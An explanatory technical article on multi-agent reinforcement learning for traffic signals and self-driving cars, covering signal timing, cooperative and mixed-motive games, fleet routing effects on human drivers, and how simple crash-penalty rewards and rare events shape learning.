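# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signals and self-driving vehicles: shared goals and safety

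## Basic ideas about traffic signals, vehicles and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn at the same time by trial and error, each acting in an environment that the others also change. In road traffic, an agent usually controls the lights at one junction or one self-driving vehicle. Designers often give the whole group one goal, such as short queues across a district or the safe arrival of every car. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) surveys the uses of MARL in transport, which also include logistics and on-demand fleets.

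### How a signalled junction works

Engineers describe a junction by its movements, which are the things a road user can do there, such as driving straight on from the north, turning left from the east or walking across the southern arm. A signal phase is a set of movements that get green at the same time, such as straight-on traffic from north and south. The current US handbook, the National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, uses "phase" more narrowly, for a timing unit that controls one or more movements and may run alongside another such unit. A cycle is one complete sequence of phases.

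Once a phase turns green, it has to stay green for a minimum time so that drivers can react. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older handbook, gives typical minimums of 10 to 15 seconds for straight-on traffic on a main road with a limit above 40 mph (64 km/h), and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green shorter than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes.

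When the phase ends, a yellow change interval warns drivers. A red clearance interval often follows, during which the old phase already shows red and the next one has not yet turned green. The common name for it, "all-red", is loose, because the interval belongs to one phase and others may still be green. The older handbook gives a formula for the length of the two intervals together, which on a level road comes to

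t + v/(2a) + (W + L)/v

where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the width of the junction and L the length of a vehicle. The first two terms set the yellow. They give the time a car needs to cover one safe stopping distance, so a driver who is too close to stop can still reach the junction before red. The last term is the time needed to cross. With the customary values (1 second, 10 feet per second squared, 20 feet), an approach at 30 mph to a junction 70 feet wide needs 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of red clearance.

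Engineers disagree about how much the red clearance interval improves safety. FHWA cites studies in which right-angle crashes fell after its introduction, but also a longer study for Minnesota's transport department that found a reduction after about a year and none in the long run. The interval also takes green time from other movements. Like the seconds a queue needs to start moving, it adds to the lost time in each cycle, so a signal that switches more often loses more time overall.

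Fixed-time control, which US engineers call pre-timed, runs the same greens in the same order whatever the traffic, usually with separate plans for different times of day. It needs no detectors and suits downtown grids, where predictable green start times help coordinate neighbouring signals. Actuated control uses detectors in the road. A phase continues while cars keep arriving and ends when a long enough gap appears or the phase reaches its maximum green. The controller can skip a phase if nobody is waiting for it. An actuated signal running on its own does not hold its green for a platoon, a group of cars travelling together from the junction upstream. Adaptive control, as FHWA defines it, changes some or all of the timing settings in real time as traffic changes. SCOOT and SCATS are long-established adaptive systems. A learned controller does a similar job but uses a trained network instead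 of a hand-built optimiser.

Minimum green times and clearance intervals usually apply under every kind of control. They are hard constraints, meaning they block an unsafe action even if the control program chooses it. Another device, the signal monitor, checks the lights themselves for conflicting displays.

### Two junctions on one street

In a simple example, two neighbouring junctions, West and East, lie on a one-way main street that runs eastward. Each has a "main" phase, which gives green to the main street, and a "side" phase, which gives green to the cross street. At West, ten cars wait on the main street and two on the cross street. At East, three cars wait on the cross street and none on the main street. Each signal picks one phase for the next minute. Every green clears the queue it serves, and cars leaving West on the main street reach East within the minute. The table shows how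 many cars are still waiting at the end.

| West shows | East shows | Waiting at West | Waiting at East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main | main | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| main | side | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| side | main | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| side | side | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, West clears its main street, but its ten cars drive one block and queue again at East. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) describes the same chain in larger networks, where the discharge of each junction becomes the inflow of the next. Signals that each tune their own timing can starve a neighbour of traffic or cause spillback, in which a queue outgrows the road space meant to hold it. Engineers traditionally address this with an offset, a planned time difference between the greens along a street that lets a platoon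 meet one green after another. Learning agents have to discover something equivalent from experience.

### Learning by trial and error

Suppose first that a single controller, the agent, runs both junctions. At each step it receives the state of its environment, here the queues, the lights and the cars between the junctions. It picks an action, which is a pair of phases, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which might be minus the number of cars waiting. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy based on the rewards, and the agent has to try some actions that look poor in case they turn out to be good. This would be disruptive or dangerous on a live street, so most training takes place in simulators.

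What the agent learns to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards over time. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, write the discounted form as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ matters on a street. If the signals decide every five seconds and a platoon takes twenty seconds to reach East, the resulting queue shows up four steps after West's green. With γ at 0.5 that queue counts for about 6 per cent of its size, and with γ at 0.95 for about 81 per cent. Albrecht and colleagues therefore treat the discount factor as part of the goal and not as a setting to tune for speed of learning.

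The usual objective is to maximize the expected return, the average total reward over all possible outcomes. A rare disaster affects this average only in proportion to its probability and the penalty the designers assigned to it. An outcome that is not included in the reward has no direct effect on the average.

### Several agents with partial views

Real signals mostly see their own approaches and little else. The standard model for a cooperative group in that position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines the model by nine parts, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

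- I is the set of agents: West and East.
- S is the set of states, each a full description of the streets. A starting distribution gives the probability of each state at the outset.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: main or side. One action from each agent makes a joint action, so there are four.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the agents take joint action a. How drivers behave enters the model here.
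- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is one number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, for example the queue lengths its own detectors report.
- O is the observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state that followed. Detector errors belong here.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps before the process ends.
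- γ is the discount factor.

A solution is a joint policy consisting of one local policy for each agent. A local policy maps the agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history helps because a single reading is incomplete. For example, East's detectors cannot detect a platoon that is just leaving West, but a record of recent arrivals can indicate when the next one is due.

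The problem is far harder when each signal sees only part of the traffic. Suppose two signals each have two possible actions and observe only whether their own main-street queue is long or short. If one controller saw both readings and they captured everything relevant, there would be 4⁴ = 256 possible rules for choosing one of the four joint actions in each of the four states. If the signals instead act separately for five steps, each needs an action for every one of the 31 observation histories it could have. That allows 2³¹, or about two billion, policies per signal and more than 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. Amato describes the worst-case complexity of an exact solution as "essentially doubly exponential". Practical methods search for good joint policies without a general guarantee of finding the best one.

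### Individual, neighbourhood and team rewards

The Dec-POMDP assumes a team reward, one score given identically to every agent. Designers can also pay each signal for its own queues alone, or for its own plus a share of its neighbours'. One formula covers the range:

reward for i = own score + β × (sum of neighbours' scores)

The reward is individual when β is 0, and it is a team reward when β is 1 and every other agent counts as a neighbour. Values of β between 0 and 1 give a neighbourhood reward.

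The difference appears if twelve cars, instead of three, wait on East's cross street. Under individual rewards, West does best by showing main, which leaves two cars at West instead of ten. East then does best by showing side, which leaves twelve cars waiting across the two junctions. The best joint choice is for both to show side, which clears both cross streets and leaves only West's ten cars waiting. A neighbourhood reward leads West to hold those cars back only if β exceeds 0.8, because at lower values West's gain of eight cars outweighs β times East's ten.

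Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, use a team reward on a simulated grid of nine junctions modelled on central Athens. Each junction's score rises with average speed and falls with queue length on its incoming roads, and the team reward is the sum of the nine scores. The reward has no collision term. Instead, a hard constraint protects against conflicting traffic by requiring a fixed five seconds of yellow and all-red at every phase change. A fixed interval suits some approaches better than others, and this one is slightly shorter than the 5.2 seconds the engineers' formula gives for the 30 mph example above.

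Rezaali and colleagues take a middle approach, dividing the network into regions of closely linked junctions and combining a local reward with a regional one.

### Moving targets and shared credit

Agents that learn in a group face non-stationarity, which means that the other agents keep changing. In the table's example, with three cars on East's cross street, suppose East learns alone from its own queue. Showing main always leaves three cars. Showing side leaves ten if West has shown main and none if it has not, so side is the better choice only when West shows main less than 30 per cent of the time. Early in training, West might show main one time in ten, and East learns to favour side. Once West improves and shows main nine times in ten, that lesson is wrong, although the road has not changed. Albrecht and colleagues note that proofs that such learning converges hold only in restricted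 cases. They also report that agents which learn independently and ignore one another often do well in practice.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent caused a result. Suppose the pair lands in the table's second row and both signals receive a team reward of minus twelve. If East had shown main, the total would have been five cars instead of twelve, so East's choice added seven. If West had shown side, the total would have been ten, so West's choice added two. A learning signal receives only the minus twelve. Some methods make this comparison by replacing the agent's action with a default one, but it is often unclear what the default should be. A car in heavy traffic has no neutral action, since braking and carrying on both affect the vehicles behind.

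### Training together, acting separately

Much of the research handles both difficulties with centralised training and decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning program can use information that no single agent will have on the street, such as the full state or the other agents' actions. One common design trains a critic, a second network that estimates how good the joint situation is and guides the updates to each agent's policy. For West and East, the critic could in effect learn the whole table, so East's training would no longer mix the times West showed main with the times it showed side. After training, the critic is no longer needed and each signal acts on its own observations, so the approach doesn't let an agent see more once it is in use. Amato notes that the approach has never had a formal definition, and he includes any method that uses central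 information during learning.

A single controller for everything quickly becomes unwieldy. Pei and colleagues use nine junctions with eight phases each, so one controller would have to choose among 8⁹, or about 134 million, joint actions. Under decentralised execution, each junction chooses among eight. Its input is 79 numbers: 64 about nearby traffic, and 15 about its own lights and those of its four neighbours.

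All nine junctions also run the same network, which is called parameter sharing. Experience from every junction trains one set of weights, which reduces the data needed and keeps the network the same size however many agents there are. Agents can still act differently when their observations differ, but the method struggles when agents in matching positions need to do different things. For example, if two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment with mirror-image views, and share a policy with no randomness, both will go or both will wait. Adding an identity number to each agent's input can help, though Albrecht and colleagues warn that a single network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies.

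For vehicles, a policy typically turns sensor readings or a summary of nearby traffic into steering and speed. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, observe that most earlier work trained one vehicle at a time, which can produce self-centred and possibly aggressive driving. Central control of all the cars on a street is unrealistic, since every car would have to send and receive its neighbours' camera and sensor data in real time. Many researchers therefore use self-play, which means training an agent among copies of itself. Albrecht and colleagues call this policy self-play, to distinguish it from a looser usage in which the agents only share a learning algorithm. Training is fast because every copy's experience improves the same policy. The method requires that the agents have interchangeable roles and see the world from their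 own position, as cars on a road largely do.

Evidence about how these systems behave comes from theory, simulation experiments, transfer tests, field trials, and records of vehicles on public roads.

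## Why traffic is modelled as a cooperative problem

A team reward suits a group of agents when the people they act for want the same outcome. Game theorists sort situations by how closely interests agree. In a common-interest setting, all agents rank outcomes the same way. In a constant-sum setting, one agent's gain is always another's loss, as when two drivers reach the last free parking space together. Between these are mixed-motive settings, where interests overlap but are not identical. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, believe that pure conflict is fairly rare in the real world, although many of the best-known successes of learning agents are in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker.

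In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) require agents with a common interest to have identical preferences over outcomes, like team-mates who win a prize together or not at all. Similar wishes are not enough, because two drivers may both want to cross first when only one can.

### One city and many car owners

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Signals in a city usually have one principal, the road authority. Signals have no interests of their own, so the authority can give every junction the same objective. Hammond and colleagues think a single principal with several agents is perhaps the most likely way for common-interest settings to arise in practice. The principal might use several agents because the work is spread over different places, because one controller would face too many choices, or because the rest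 can carry on if one fails, and all three reasons apply to traffic lights.

Agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate, meaning that they choose actions that don't fit together. Suppose the junctions West and East receive a team reward and both show green to their side streets, leaving ten cars waiting. Switching both to the main street would leave only five, but switching either one alone would leave more than ten. If the pair learns by small separate changes, it can therefore get stuck at ten. Driving on the left or on the right raises the same difficulty, since each works only if everybody does it. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two driving models with different national rules for emergency vehicles got in each other's way.

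Self-driving vehicles have many principals, including passengers, private owners and rival companies, but Hammond and colleagues consider the goals of vehicles sharing a road close enough to identical to treat them as a team. They argue that a collision between two autonomous vehicles would harm both far more than either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Dafoe and colleagues also see many chances for road users to gain together. For example, a car could warn those behind it of debris or understand a police officer's wave.

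### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Each can go or yield. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −100, −100 | 2, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

When two cars meet at a crossing, the one that goes first gets a payoff of 2, and the one that yields gets 1 because it can follow. If both yield, neither moves, and if both go, they crash. This is close to the game of chicken, which *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) also applies to two cars at an intersection. In the usual version of chicken, each player prefers both yielding to yielding alone. Here yielding alone is better, since at least one car clears the crossing.

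The game has two equilibria in which neither car chooses at random: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. In an equilibrium, neither car can do better by changing only its own choice. The payoffs give the cars no basis for choosing between the two.

They can, however, each choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other car goes. Going is worth 2(1 − p) − 100p on average, and yielding is worth p. A car will mix the two only if they are worth the same:

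2(1 − p) − 100p = p, so p = 2/103

Each car then goes about 1.9 per cent of the time. Both wait in (101/103)² of meetings, or about 96 per cent. Exactly one car goes in about 3.8 per cent, and both go and crash in (2/103)², or about one in 2,650. The average payoff is 0.02 per car, far below the 1 a car gets by always letting the other pass. Raising the crash penalty from 100 to 1,000 reduces crashes to about one in 250,000 meetings, but both cars then wait in 99.6 per cent of them.

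A team reward alone doesn't solve this either. Suppose each car receives the sum of both payoffs, which is 3 if exactly one goes, 0 if both yield and −200 if both go. The cars now have a common interest, and the reward is the same whichever goes first, but they have no way to tell their roles apart. If they must still use the same random rule, their best option is for each to go with probability 3/206. Both then wait in about 97 per cent of meetings, and the team averages 0.04 points out of a possible 3.

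### Priority rules and traffic lights

A priority rule supplies the missing difference between the two cars. If the law requires drivers to give way to the car on the right, the cars' positions determine which goes first, so they need no signal or random choice. Neither car gains by breaking the rule if it expects the other to follow it. The rule prevents both crashes and mutual waiting in the situations it covers. It doesn't resolve a four-way crossing with a car on every arm, because each car has another to its right.

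A traffic light does the same job with a signal that drivers can see. Suppose it picks one car at random and shows it green and the other red. The car with green expects the other to yield, so it gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting. The car with red expects the other to go, so it gets 1 by waiting and −100 by going. Both do best to obey, and each averages 1.5 points, about 77 times what they get in the random equilibrium.

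In a correlated equilibrium, a device recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the advice. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the traffic light as its everyday example. The light produces a mixture of "A goes" and "B goes" that two drivers choosing independently could not produce. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) works through a similar game in which each driver's penalty is only 5 for a crash and 1 for a delay. Neither driver gains by ignoring the device in that game either, so the result does not depend on a very large crash penalty.

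The way crossings are coordinated also affects fairness. *Quantum Strategic Game Theory* (2010) points out that the two equilibria without randomness leave open which car should cross, while the random equilibrium treats the cars alike but wastes most of the benefit. An alternating light gives each car its turn, whereas a fixed priority for the main road prevents crashes just as well but always favours the same drivers.

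All this depends on drivers trusting one another to obey. If drivers facing red go anyway with probability q, a driver with green does better by going only while 2(1 − q) − 100q > q, or q < 2/103. If more than about one driver in fifty ran the red, a driver with green would do better to stop. On real streets, enforcement and the red clearance interval reduce this danger. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) treats driving rules as constraints on what drivers may do, not only as advice they follow out of self-interest, which is closer to the hard constraints inside a signal controller.

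On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars sometimes request confirmation before going, and so many did so at once that the resulting backlog caused delays and added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to clear up if each vehicle is treated as independent rather than as part of a larger system. The cars all acted for the same company and had no conflicting interests over who went first,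 so the blockage looks more like miscoordination than conflict.

### Who has to wait

A city can give its signals one objective, but the people waiting at them still have different interests. Suppose a signal can either keep the main road green, which makes one side-street driver wait 100 seconds longer, or let that driver through, which delays twenty main-road cars by 6 seconds each, or 120 seconds in total. A controller that minimises total delay will make the side-street driver wait.

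If another twenty cars then approach on the main road, the sum again favours holding the driver. Their earlier wait doesn't affect it, because each further second counts the same. A second car on the side street would change the answer, since holding two cars adds 200 seconds of delay. Where a second car seldom comes, one person could wait for a very long time unless a maximum red time forces a change. Adding up the squares of the delays would instead favour letting the single driver through, with a total of 720 against 10,000 for holding them. Neither formula is correct on technical grounds, so the city has to decide how much a long wait for one person matters compared with short waits for many.

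Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, tested this choice in a simulation of five signalised junctions along a main road in Esslingen, Germany. They started from a reconstruction of SCOOT and SCATS, adaptive systems whose exact workings are trade secrets, and made two separate changes. One makes the controller consider the total time vehicles on the opposing roads have waited when it divides up green time. The other can end a green early for a vehicle that has just arrived at a red light, and restores the lost green time in the next cycle. They judged the results by four definitions of fairness: equal delays, the best outcome for the worst-off driver, the least total travel time, and the lowest average delay. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same delay.

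| Controller | Gini of delays | Longest delay (s) | Total travel time (h) | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 0.641 | 2,677 | 411 | 325 |
| Standard adaptive | 0.509 | 878 | 326 | 127 |
| Waiting times counted | 0.499 | 852 | 314 | 114 |
| Green cut short | 0.496 | 808 | 331 | 129 |

Which of the two changes ranks higher depends on how fairness is defined. Cutting greens short gives the most equal delays and the shortest maximum delay, while counting waiting times gives the lowest total and average delay. The maximum delay varied by hundreds of seconds between runs, though, so the difference between 808 and 852 seconds means little. The much larger difference between fixed and adaptive control suggests that efficiency and fairness often go together.

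The benefit to drivers from side roads is less clear. Median delay fell from 115 to 98 seconds for trips that began on the main road and from 138 to 129 seconds for those that began on side roads, but the difference between the groups grew from 22 seconds to 31. The paper's mean delays rose for both groups, while the difference shrank from 6 seconds to 2. The conclusion that the change reduces discrimination against side roads therefore depends on using means rather than medians.

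A learned controller can neglect quiet approaches too. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) simulates 18 junctions in Colorado Springs without traffic lights, where self-driving vehicles decide whether to stop or go and hold back the human drivers behind them when they stop. Each self-driving vehicle is rewarded for clearing its own queue and penalised when the queues on the eight approaches are unequal. Under an earlier learned controller with no such penalty, at least one approach had an average wait above 60 seconds for 270 to 437 seconds at a stretch. When 90 per cent of vehicles were self-driving, the new controller cut the longest such stretch to about 140 seconds, 63 per cent less than under the earlier controller. The new controller also had a new warning signal about conflicting traffic, so the comparison does not isolate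 the effect of the penalty for unequal queues.

### Driving as a mixed-motive game

The two-car game is mixed-motive because both cars want to avoid a crash and each wants to go first. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe driving in the same way in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, since each road user has its own destination but must also coordinate with others through shared norms. They add that agents trained only by self-play to arrive safely may settle on conventions that people do not share, and might even learn to reach their destinations in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

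The conflict between vehicles is small where safety is concerned. In the game, going first instead of second is worth one point, and avoiding a crash is worth at least 101. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, classify crossing a junction as competitive, but they find that merging onto a motorway becomes cooperative in practice because avoiding a collision is in every vehicle's interest. They expect merging to become competitive again in very heavy traffic, when road space is scarce. It is therefore reasonable to assume that cars have nearly the same interests when teaching them to keep clear of each other.

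The cooperative model is a poor guide to who gives way. A driver who knows that the other car always yields does best by going every time, and gets 2 while the other gets 1. This is easier because a crash is so harmful that the cautious car has a lot to lose by resisting. Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars that did well among themselves have struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. Training with a team reward does not prepare a car for this, since neither car gains by pushing in under that reward.

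Assuming that cars share a goal also hides the problem of broken promises. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a driver in busy traffic might make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car will move on and not stay in front. Cars with exactly the same goal would have no reason to break such a promise, but cars with different owners might, so they need some way to make promises believable.

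### Fleets that choose routes together

Route choice affects travel time but hardly affects the risk of a crash, so shared danger is a much weaker reason to model it as a cooperative problem. A fleet whose vehicles cooperate perfectly with each other can still leave everyone else worse off.

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 commuters who choose daily between two routes. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but slows quickly as traffic grows. Route B takes 15 minutes and has more room. With q cars on a route, the travel time is

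t = t₀ × (1 + (q/Q)²)

where t₀ is the empty-road time and Q is 500 for A and 800 for B. If every driver simply took the quicker route, about 755 would use A, and both routes would take 16.4 minutes. The lowest possible average is 14.8 minutes, with about 597 cars on A. Those drivers would need only 12.1 minutes, but the 403 on B would need 18.8, longer than before. Even a goal that covers everyone thus asks some people to lose time for the others.

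The simulated commuters learned from experience and had personal tastes, so they did not split exactly as in this calculation. After 200 days, a fleet under central control replaced some of them. When the fleet was small and minimised its own total travel time, it sent all its cars along A, which made its own trips faster and human drivers' trips slower. A large fleet moves some of its cars to B, because the cars it adds to A mostly delay its own vehicles. This makes A faster for everybody there. In the main simulations, when the fleet made up more than about 25 per cent of traffic, travel times improved for both groups, and human drivers gained more than the fleet did. The fleet could predict exactly how many people would take each route, which no real operator can do.

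Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaced 377 of them with self-driving cars that learned their routes without communicating. They tested six rewards. The table shows the percentage change in average travel time for five of them. A plus sign means shorter trips.

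| What each car's reward counted | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own time | +4.6 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Its own time and the fleet's average | +4.3 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Its own time and everyone's average | +4.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Everyone's average only | −23.1 | +0.3 | −7.1 |
| Longer trips for human drivers | −36.3 | −5.4 | −15.1 |

The reward in the fourth row is the closest to a team reward for the whole town, and it made traffic slower overall. Credit assignment is a likely reason. One car among 1,200 barely changes the average, so its reward depends little on whether it chose a good route.

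In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) trained each self-driving car to minimise its own travel time plus 0.1 times its marginal cost, the delay it causes to others. They measured this delay by rerunning each simulated day without the car and recording how much time the other vehicles saved. In a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 40 per cent self-driving cars, selfish routing made human drivers' trips 1.7 per cent longer than before the cars arrived. With the marginal cost term, the increase was 1.1 per cent. The self-driving cars did about as well as they did without it, and overall travel time improved slightly. A weight of 0.5 helped human drivers further but made the whole system slower. The method required more than four million extra simulation runs for 10,000 days of training.

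Owners might not choose such a reward, because a selfish one could make their trips faster. When Psarou and colleagues gave the considerate reward only to the tenth of self-driving cars whose choices mattered most, those cars were 0.2 per cent slower than the human drivers they replaced, while the selfish ones were 4.2 per cent faster. Economists' usual answer is a toll equal to the cost of the delay that each traveller causes, which would make the considerate route cheaper.

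Competition for customers could make matters worse. When Jamróz, Akman and colleagues allowed drivers to join or leave the fleet, the strategies that deliberately slowed down human drivers won it the largest share. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, found a related result in a mathematical model with parallel routes. If people differ in how much they like automated driving, an operator attracts the most customers by varying its routing unpredictably from day to day. Only the operator knows each morning which route it will crowd, so independent drivers face trips that are sometimes quick and sometimes very slow, and have to leave early to be safe. These are predictions about incentives, and neither study involved a real operator.

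Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, call for tools to monitor and regulate how autonomous vehicles choose routes. A city would first have to recognise a coordinated fleet, whose cars otherwise drive like any others. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) develops a theory for detecting such fleets, but assumes the city already knows how many vehicles take part and which strategy they follow.

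## What a reward for arriving unharmed does to learning

Cars on the same road share an interest in not crashing, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward. The simplest one gives a car +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the car arrives with probability a and crashes with probability c, its expected return, ignoring the discount factor, is a − c. A parked car gets 0, so driving has a higher expected return whenever arrival is more likely than a crash. Even a car that crashed on 49 trips in 100 and completed the other 51 would do better than one that never moved.

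Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turn this kind of break-even point into a distance. If a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, the average distance it drives per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + ½) × trip length

With a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, the break-even crash probability p is one half, so a car on 10 km trips can crash every 15 km and still break even. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites rates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. For the car to break even at one crash per 800,000 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 80,000 times the reward for arriving.

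Knox and colleagues ran this check on nine published reward functions for self-driving, one of them written for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. The other two still allowed a higher crash rate than the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The stricter of the two allowed about 2,000 times that estimate.

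Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated cars with nearly the plain reward: +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for each collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. A car could continue after a collision, so one that hit something once and then arrived scored 0.25, more than a car that stayed put. The cars still learned to drive. They are meant to serve as the other traffic in tests of self-driving systems. In 10,000 unseen scenes of nine seconds each, 99.8 per cent reached their goal and 0.44 per cent collided. If a car covers 100 metres in such a scene, that is about one collision every 23 km.

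### What the score leaves out

Without discounting, a slow arrival is worth as much as a fast one. Cornelisse and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, so arriving one second later cuts the discounted reward by about 10 per cent. Under the plain reward, a car otherwise certain to arrive would accept up to a 4.8 per cent risk of crashing at the moment of arrival to save one second.

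Near misses don't affect the score, so passing a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare earns the same reward as passing with two metres. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes rewards that add a penalty based on time-to-collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Time-to-collision is a surrogate safety measure, a quantity that stands in for crashes. Using it in a reward makes it a proxy reward, a measurable score that replaces the outcome the designers want. Time-to-collision misses some dangers. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has no time-to-collision because the gap isn't closing, yet it would hit the car ahead if that car braked.

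The plain reward is also the same after a scraped bumper as after a fatal crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a collision penalty that rises with speed, C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a weight. The penalty doubles from 1.5C at 5 m/s to 3C at 20 m/s, while the car's kinetic energy increases 16-fold.

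The reward also doesn't account for fault, so a car standing at a red light gets −1 when another car runs into it. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises a car only if it could have avoided the collision by slowing down or changing lane. The paper reports that the car became too cautious with that penalty alone, so the reward also includes a term for speed.

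People outside the cars affect the reward only when a car hits them, and sometimes not even then. Knox and colleagues list pedestrians, cyclists, local residents and the government among those with a stake in how a car drives. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, pedestrians follow fixed paths, and the reward has no separate term for hitting one. The plain reward also leaves out a driver who has to brake hard behind a learning car, or a crash that its lane change causes between two other cars.

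### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed that a larger crash penalty makes the safer policy score higher but also makes learning harder. In its example, a car learns to overtake. A trip without a crash scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a crash scores −r.

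In the extreme case, a reckless policy scores 1 on every trip except when it crashes, which happens with probability p. A cautious policy never crashes and scores −1 every time. The reckless policy has an expected return of (1 − p) − pr. Caution pays only if this is below −1, which requires

r > 2/p − 1

If p is one in a million, r has to be about 2 million. The return is then either 1 or −r, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

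p(1 − p)(1 + r)² ≈ pr²

which comes to about 4 million. Averaging over n independent trips divides the variance by n. Estimating the mean return to within 1 (one standard error) therefore takes about 4 million trips, and an error of 1 is already half the range of ordinary scores. An error of 0.1 would take 400 million. In one million trips there is a 37 per cent chance of no crash at all, and then the reckless policy looks perfect.

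The root of the problem is the rarity of crashes, not the size of the penalty. Suppose a crash has probability p per trip and caution lowers the reward by only a small amount g per trip. A penalty of g/p is then enough to make caution worthwhile, and the variance of the reward is about g²/p. To detect a difference of g, the designers need about g²/p divided by g², or 1/p trips, whatever g is. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because only trips with a crash provide information about crashes.

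This directly affects policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms that let the car drive and then make its actions more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. One crash in a million trips makes every action in that trip less likely, with a weight of 2 million, although most of those actions had nothing to do with the crash. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, a trip had about 250 steps. The usual remedy is to subtract a typical return first, but the typical return is just as hard to estimate.

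Liu and Feng (2024) prove in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that if safety-critical events make up one sample in a million, learning from all the data gives updates with at least a million times the variance of learning from those events alone. The proof assumes that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the update on average, and that updates are about as large for ordinary events as for critical ones, which is most plausible early in training. They also point out that as a car gets safer, it meets fewer of the events it still has to learn from.

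Near misses are one possible source of extra information. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that using them lowers the variance of crash estimates without more crash data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that the link between near-accidents and accidents holds in the hardest rare cases, which are the ones that matter here.

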